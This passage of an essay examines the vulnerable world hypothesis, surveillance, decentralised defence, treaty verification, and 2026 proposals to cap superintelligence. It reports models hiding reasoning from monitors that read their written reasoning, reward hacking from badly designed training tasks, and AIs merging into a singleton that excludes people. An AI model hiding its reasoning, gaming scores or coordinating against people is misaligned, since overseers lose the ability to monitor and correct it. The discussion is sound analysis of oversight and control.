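Much of the argument is the same as in 1997, when Bostrom was already worried about one attacker in a million. The panopticon is Dan Clemmensen's idea of surveilling the entire population, but with ordinary cameras instead of nanotechnology.

Biology has mostly replaced nanotechnology as the example of a weapon a small group could make. This makes the argument more pressing, because nobody has built an assembler but germs already copy themselves. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people spending a year making a weapon. If they could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive even if other groups did the same, but if they could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

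Bostrom's separation of policing from governance is new, and so is his argument about timing. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions. Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He is also more cautious than in 1997, saying that he is giving one reason for surveillance and global governance, not judging whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

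### How likely is a black ball?

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true and does not estimate its probability, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The lack of an estimate is a serious gap, because he also says the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable to easy mass destruction and warned against relying too much on governance.

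The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that no ordinary experiment can test the hypothesis, because it covers every technology anyone might ever invent. People therefore rely on intuitions from their own fields, and a physicist who has studied chain reactions will expect more nasty surprises than an economist.

Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If the chemistry works, though, the inhabitants could learn very little about their danger from their long history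 without fires, because nobody had known how to start one.

### Who controls the tags?

A government could use the tags against its opponents. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique, treats the panopticon as his plan, but a reader's comment on it objects that he discusses these dangers too. Leaving the system switched off would not help much, since whoever seized power could turn it on.

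He replies that refusing to build the system might not avoid the danger, because frightened governments might hurriedly build something worse after a disaster. A careful system built in calmer times could make that unnecessary. This is plausible as long as the careful system works, but if an attacker got past it, people would probably demand that the government remove the system's safeguards.

Whoever does the policing might also cause the disaster. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes this point in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). One of his examples is risky government-funded virus research, which he thinks may have started the Covid pandemic. That origin is disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a police force that answers to a government may be reluctant to shut down that government's own laboratory, however closely it watches everybody else.

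### Could each country police itself?

Every government has a strong interest in preventing a pandemic that would kill its own citizens, so countries might police such dangers without a world authority forcing them to. But if each of the United Nations' 193 members had a 99.9% chance of getting through a year without anyone releasing a deadly germ, there would be only an 82% chance that all of them did.

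A world government would improve those odds only if it policed badly run countries better than they policed themselves. Money from richer countries might do as much good, since even the $81 system would cost a tenth of the average income in a country where that income is $800. A government that refused on principle would be harder to deal with, because outsiders would have to persuade or force it.

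Most countries could start with much less drastic measures. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Like the atomic plan of 1946 and CRN's locked nanofactories, this approach reduces what needs to be watched. It would not stop people from making a weapon with common equipment, and DNA customers could look for a supplier in a country with weaker rules.

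### Defence without a central authority

Surveillance would matter less if attacks did little damage. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they do not hand more power to a central authority. He calls this approach "d/acc" and developed it further in 2025. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Bostrom had recommended since 2002 that protective technologies come before dangerous ones, but he did not add Buterin's condition about central authority.

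Buterin describes a pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and people carry pocket testers that beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak dies out within two months.

Even if those 60% stopped spreading the virus completely, the other 40% would still spread it, so the outbreak would shrink only if each case would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 people. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population with no immunity. For a virus that contagious, even with the masks, the filters would have to prevent more than five-sixths of infections for the outbreak to shrink.

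Buterin also has a political reason for preferring defence. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of chaos followed by permanent rule by the strongest, who can justify it by offering protection. Good defences would remove that justification. His argument is close to Feynman's 1997 suggestion that overlapping immune systems with no single owner could protect the world from grey goo.

But somebody has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to get the market to supply them. A café owner who installs filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to strangers her customers would otherwise have infected. Taxes and subsidies could correct this, but governments would have to adopt them.

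There may also be no defence against some weapons. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the examples of a cheap recipe for a large black hole and of grey goo that is easy to make and hard to stop. He finds only the black hole recipe implausible. The only protection against such weapons would be to keep people from developing them, which would again require policing.

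Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build good defences. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies could not favour one country. However, any one body could shut down industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. Buterin strongly distrusts central power, but he would accept a narrow form of global governance in an emergency.

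### Looking for the bomb and nothing else

A bomb-sniffing dog can find explosives in a suitcase without revealing anything else about its contents. Ben Garfinkel, Andrew Trask and colleagues have proposed handling data in a similar way, which they call structured transparency. Cryptography can let a computer analyse information that nobody is allowed to read, and release only the answer to an agreed question. Bostrom suggests using this for surveillance, in a system that could operate only if several independent parties all gave permission. A tag could then send nothing unless it recognised a weapon.

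Nielsen calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some practical, that the system would stop catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are today. He finds it encouraging that past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that built them and had little outside oversight, because this means designers have hardly tried to do better. He also says that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, yet seems to do people relatively little harm.

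Apple cannot arrest anyone, though, and its customers can buy another phone. Selective surveillance also requires somebody to know what to look for. Bomb-sniffing dogs learn to find known explosives, but a black ball might be something nobody has seen before. A tag that reports only known weapons will miss it, but making the tag report anything unusual will reveal much of people's private lives.

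The list of forbidden things would therefore need regular updates, and adding a pamphlet would be technically as easy as adding a new toxin. Independent parties could refuse to approve the pamphlet, but only while they remained independent. Their independence would be easier to ensure if some of them were foreign governments, but there would be no foreign governments under a world government.

### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

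Computer security is a useful test of whether defence can keep up, because AI has quickly made attacks cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They broke into some systems and knocked some services offline.

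According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers' tools search for systems they can reach over the internet and rapidly try lists of weak passwords. The tools can find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said that the attackers were not exploiting new vulnerabilities, and that basic security practices had become even more important.

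This supports Buterin's view that defence can work without a central authority watching every possible attacker. It also supports Nielsen's point about who pays, because many organisations had not taken these precautions. In ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the centre's head, Richard Horne, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap".

Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, one of the technology chiefs at the National Cyber Security Centre, warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up. A criminal can let an AI agent loose on a hospital's network without caring what it breaks, but a hospital that uses an agent for defence has to avoid breaking its own systems.

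The simplicity of these attacks may also make defence look stronger than it is. Attackers have little reason to search for new flaws while so many systems are easy to break into. If everybody fixed their passwords, attackers would have to look for other flaws, and AI could help them. An NCSC project that used advanced AI to search government code found hundreds of potential problems in its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The government can fix those problems before anyone exploits them, but an organisation that fixes its flaws more slowly than attackers find them will be worse off than before.

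Policing individuals would do little about many of the most serious attacks. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and about 75% were believed to be linked to states. Britain could put a tag on every resident and still not stop a hacker working for Russian intelligence. Stopping that hacker would take an agreement with Russia or an authority that could overrule it.

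### Why germs may be harder to stop

A country can survive many cyberattacks. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant ones in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. If each had been an attempt to release a germ that could kill billions, stopping 79 of them would still have left one that could cause a catastrophe.

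Biological defences are also slower to repair. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and a victim can restore lost files from a backup. A new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, and the germ spreads in the meantime. Suppose cases double every three days and a vaccine takes 100 days. Starting from one case, the germ could infect everyone in the world before the vaccine was ready. If filters and masks slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 cases by then.

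An attacker might also design a germ to defeat a vaccine. Nielsen cites research in which scientists accidentally made mousepox much more lethal, and later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. He worries that somebody could make a similar change to smallpox.

On the other hand, a hacker can try thousands of passwords and learn from every failure, while someone who makes a germ cannot easily test how it spreads among people without starting the outbreak. Making a germ also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, all of which give the police something to look for. A good air filter can remove an airborne germ that nobody has identified, so it doesn't need the constantly updated list that selective surveillance would. But filters would have to be in place before the attack, and they wouldn't stop a germ that spreads through water or insect bites.

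## 2004 to today: keeping agreements without a central ruler

An air filter works whatever other people do, whereas an arms race stops only if rivals agree to hold back and then do so. One way to ensure they do is to put an authority over them. But if technology makes it easy to reach agreements and check that they are kept, rivals may be able to manage without one.

In 1998 Alexander Chislenko, an Extropian, hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind", in which many agents with different goals coordinate without coercion, and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". He was discussing Vernor Vinge's prediction that minds smarter than ours would soon transform the world. Chislenko expected cheap transactions and secure communication to dissolve large, slow-changing organisations. He had begun a model called the Hypereconomy, where some agents would coordinate the others and settle who owned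 which knowledge without forcing anybody. He also wanted safeguards, but he didn't explain what would happen to an agent that ignored them.

### What better inspection does for a treaty

A country that is tempted to break a treaty can compare what it would gain with what it risks. If *G* is the gain, *P* the penalty and *p* the chance that inspectors catch it, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *P* > *G*

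To deter cheating on an agreement, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain if the chance of detection is 20%, but only about 1.1 times the gain if the chance is 90%.

Good detection would also help a world government, since police who catch nearly everyone can rely on mild punishments. But independent countries need it more. A government that seldom catches offenders can compensate with harsh sentences, while countries can do little to punish one another short of war, and often can only stop keeping their own side of the deal.

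Suppose a treaty is worth 3 units a year to each member, and cheating brings a single gain of 10. A member caught cheating loses the treaty's benefits for ten years, a total of 30 units. If the chance of detection is 90%, the expected loss is 27, so members keep the treaty without outside enforcement, but if it is 20%, the expected loss is only 6, so they cheat. Better inspection could therefore make a treaty self-enforcing, as the mutual restraint Deudney favoured would require.

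Inspectors also make mistakes, and a country that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If they wrongly accuse an honest member with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *P* > *G*. At *q* = 10%, the necessary penalty rises from 1.1 to 1.25 times the gain if inspectors catch 90% of violations, and from 5 to 10 times if they catch 20%.

Inspectors are more likely to catch slow cheating than fast cheating. If they have a 20% chance of finding a secret bomb programme each year, they have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years. At that rate, they would have only about an 11% chance of catching a project that takes six months. Patient inspectors could therefore do quite well against the weapons of 1946 but badly against a sudden jump in AI.

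Detection also achieves little if the penalty is too small. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch their missile factories, although neither had authority over the other. In 2014 the Americans accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, the Americans had detected the cheating but had no penalty large enough to make Russia stop.

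### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz, an Israeli computer scientist, described in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how a promise could enforce itself immediately, with no inspectors and no later punishment. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A typical version gives a player these points:

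| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. Both players therefore defect and get 1, although they could have had 3 each.

Now suppose each player has to submit a computer program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One player submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect." If the other player submits the same program, both get 3. If the other player changes even one line to cheat, the programs no longer match, the original defects, and the cheater gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so this is an equilibrium.

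Open code can also make very unfair agreements credible, because the same trick supports any outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves. For example, one program could be written to defect only 60% of the time on the condition that its partner always cooperates. It would average 4.2 points and its partner 1.2. The partner would still do better by accepting, because refusing would bring only 1.

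Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since an extra space in the code ends cooperation. Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues fixed this in 2014 with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different styles.

Today's AI systems do not meet the conditions for this. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can translate into rules, so nobody can prove what they will do. A company that showed a rival those numbers would also be handing over the system itself. An AI's written reasoning may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has acknowledged that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He also said that Claude Mythos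 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written reasoning when told to do so.

Rival governments could avoid part of this problem by negotiating through the same published model. They could compare digital fingerprints of their files to check that the copies match, without understanding how the model works. But a matching file does not prove that the other government is running it, or that its army will follow the agreement it negotiates. Governments can also overrule their models, unlike Tennenholtz's players, who are bound by their programs once the game starts.

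### From agreement to merger

Rival machines could solve the problem of hidden code by building a new machine together. Each would check every part as it was added, and then both would hand over their resources to the new machine, so neither would have to trust the other's original code.

Wei Dai, who had looked for a way to stop Hanson's space race without a ruler, suggested in 2019 that AIs might coordinate far more cheaply than people by merging like this. The new machine would pursue a weighted combination of what its makers wanted. If *U* and *V* measure how well an outcome suits each of them, it would maximise

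*wU* + (1 − *w*)*V*

where the two sides bargain over the weight *w*.

If one AI wants forests and another wants observatories, they can avoid a war by merging into one. They can also do better than an equal split of the land by putting the forests in wet valleys and the observatories on dry mountains. Nobody has to enforce the bargain afterwards, because no separate party remains that could break it.

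So the most reliable form of cooperation between these machines would produce a singleton, or at least a step towards one. If six of ten equal powers merged, the other four would each face an opponent six times as strong, and would be wise to join before the terms got worse. This is Bostrom's 1997 merger argument, but with much less need for war. Such cooperation may also exclude people, since a person can't prove what she will do next year by letting others inspect her brain, and the machines may therefore prefer to deal with one another.

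Machines that could merge might still stay separate and make treaties if they valued independence for its own sake. But Dai's suggestion undermines the idea that better cooperation naturally keeps power dispersed.

### Bargains that cost almost nothing

Chislenko's hope can also be applied to people. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could often settle conflicts privately if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a bar makes $500 a night from late music, and each of 200 neighbours would pay $4 for quiet. If each paid the bar $3 to stop the music, it would receive $600 and everybody would be better off. But arranging this would take each neighbour an evening, which is worth more than $4 to most people, so they leave the matter to the council, which sets a closing time for every bar in town.

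Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could make such deals practical. Each person's agent would use its owner's preferences to negotiate with thousands of others. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues made a related argument about markets the same year in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate, write contracts, check identities and find out what people want. They also expect new problems, such as agents flooding a market with offers and sellers making prices harder to compare. They think only evidence can show whether people will gain overall.

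Easier bargaining would weaken a common argument for large governments. Regions that disagree about roads, water or pollution could settle each dispute separately instead of accepting one set of rules. In Spolaore's model, regions that gain from a union could also pay the unhappy ones more easily. Easier bargaining would also help a world government, which could write better laws if it knew how much each person would pay to avoid them. But people could keep the benefits of bargaining without giving up the right to leave.

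Easier negotiation does not remove people's reasons for refusing a deal. A neighbour asked to pay $3 for quiet can claim she doesn't mind the music, keep her money and still enjoy the quiet if the others pay. If an agreement needs everyone's consent, a hold-out can demand most of the gain. Even if each of 193 countries independently has a 99% chance of accepting a treaty, there is only a 14% chance that all of them will. Faster agents won't help with a country that is holding out on purpose. Towns deal with hold-outs by letting a majority bind everyone, and a world that did the same would have gone some way towards a world government.

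Bargains also favour whoever can most easily walk away. If the neighbours are poor and can pay only $2 each, they raise $400 and the music continues, even though they lose as much sleep as rich neighbours would. Between countries, the starting point depends partly on force. A country with the only assemblers could charge the others for not invading them, and a more efficient bargaining system would only speed up the payments.

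The bar might also take the $600 and play music anyway. The neighbours could sue, but they would be relying on a court and police. A market with very low bargaining costs can therefore still need a state to enforce its agreements. Rival powers have no court that can compel them, so they would again have to rely on detecting and penalising violations.

### Encryption as a brake on central control

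The cypherpunks, a group that wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, thought they could do without the court. In his *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* of 1988, Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, predicted that people would trade and make contracts over networks without knowing each other's real names, which would make it very hard for governments to tax or regulate them. May admitted that the same methods would let people sell stolen goods and national secrets, and might even create markets for assassination.

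Ten years later Dai proposed a currency, *b-money*, for such a community. He was fascinated by an anarchy in which government would be "permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary" because nobody can threaten a person they can't identify or find. To enforce a contract, each party would put down a deposit, and an arbitrator would help decide who got the deposits if something went wrong.

Deposits follow the same arithmetic as treaties. If cheating would bring a trader $1,000 and the arbitrator catches 90% of cheats, a deposit of a little over $1,100 is enough to deter cheating. Deposits could work well for traders who never meet. They fail for the largest prizes, such as control of the world, because no deposit is worth as much and the winner could take the money back from whoever held it.

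May's argument was also limited to information, and a government can still act on people's bodies and property. It can tax land without reading anyone's messages, and a gnat-sized camera can record someone typing a password. Large AI systems need data centres, which are hard to hide. Encryption would make a world government harder to run, but it probably could not prevent one.

Encryption would also protect the people Bostrom feared, because it can hide instructions for making a deadly germ as well as it hides a dissident's pamphlet. Someone who thinks small groups could soon destroy the world has reason to regret strong encryption, while someone who mainly fears tyranny has reason to welcome it.

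Bostrom conceded in 2005 that cryptography might hinder a centralised singleton, and he thought the obstacle would grow as more of life and the economy moved online. But cryptography might help his rulerless singleton, which is based on a shared code. Members could sign their dealings in a way that nobody could forge, which would make it easier for them to recognise one another.

Most encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems. In 2026 AI began to find better ways. On 2 December the US National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, said that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that experts said existing encryption was not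 broken.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. But the new standards may also face attacks. A few days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had reported that its models had found a theoretical method for attacking some of the problems that encryption relies on, though nobody can yet use it in practice.

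New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Even if the current government can't read a dissident's encrypted messages, one that takes power in ten years may be able to.

These discoveries suggest that encryption may restrain everyone except whoever has the best AI. The two companies told the American government before the public, and they are not publishing their methods. That is sensible if the aim is to keep criminals out, but for a time a few organisations know about weaknesses in encryption that everyone else still relies on. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing,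 arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Even a superintelligence could not break every code. If two people share a secret string of random digits as long as their message, and use it only once, the scrambled message contains no information about the original. Governments can send such keys by courier, but billions of strangers who want to trade online cannot. If AI defeated ordinary encryption, powerful states would still keep their secrets from one another, but private citizens would lose theirs. The world would remain multipolar, but in the opposite of the way May wanted.

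### A limit on superintelligence without an enforcer

In late 2026 the leading American AI companies began to discuss an agreement of roughly this kind. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards.

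Altman and Brockman want a competitive industry with many successful companies, and they see shared standards as a way to keep careless companies from overtaking careful ones. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that they did not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

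Parties that agree on a limit must also agree on how to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the company's model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece has risen from about 37% to 47%.

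Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a perplexity score of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Perplexity stays useful even after models can answer every question on an exam benchmark, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki thinks that as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so limits would have to become increasingly precise.

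In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

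Figures Kaplan used, as IT之家 reports them, show how much this matters. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Log perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that the measure would be easy to manipulate. He cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to target it. A company could stay just within the limit and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks this could make models more dangerous, because badly designed practice tasks can teach them to chase scores or pursue goals that nobody intended.

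There are also cruder ways to cheat. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece, another splits it in two, and the whole word is equally hard for both to predict. The second model's average difficulty per piece is half the first's, though it is no more intelligent. Companies could fix this by measuring difficulty per letter, but they would have to agree on many such rules.

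They would also have to agree on a test. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check the results. If it published the code, other companies could train their models to do well or badly on it. An independent examiner could keep a test secret and run it inside every company, but the companies would have to let the examiner in.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He calls for outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, like the supervisors who work inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Kaplan also wants evaluators, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Several measures together would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but they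 would also give companies more to argue about.

Without evaluators, a promise to slow down is hard to check. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. The delay probably did happen, since Anthropic also mentioned one in its stock market listing documents, but that is evidence only because a court could punish the company for lying in them.

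Amodei also thinks companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, which are legally difficult for competitors to arrange alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Some lawmakers say this is too weak and want to ban superintelligence. Either law could bind American companies without a world government, but both rely on a central authority inside the United States.

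No such authority has power over both the United States and China. Amodei's last step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and he treats checking their compliance as a serious problem. The treaty that MIRI drafted in 2025 proposes counting computer chips, which would help because chips are much easier to find than ideas. But a treaty would need a low threshold for the size of the training runs it covers. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so a treaty that covered only larger runs would have missed them.

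The United States may be able to slow its AI development without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

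If that is right, a leader can be somewhat cautious even when its rival has promised nothing. But this advantage lasts only while the rival is behind. A Chinese company that caught up would no longer depend on American models, and could pull ahead if American companies slowed down further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also raises the question of whether developers who publish their models would accept a shared cap at all. Once one of them has released a model above the limit, no later agreement can take back the copies.
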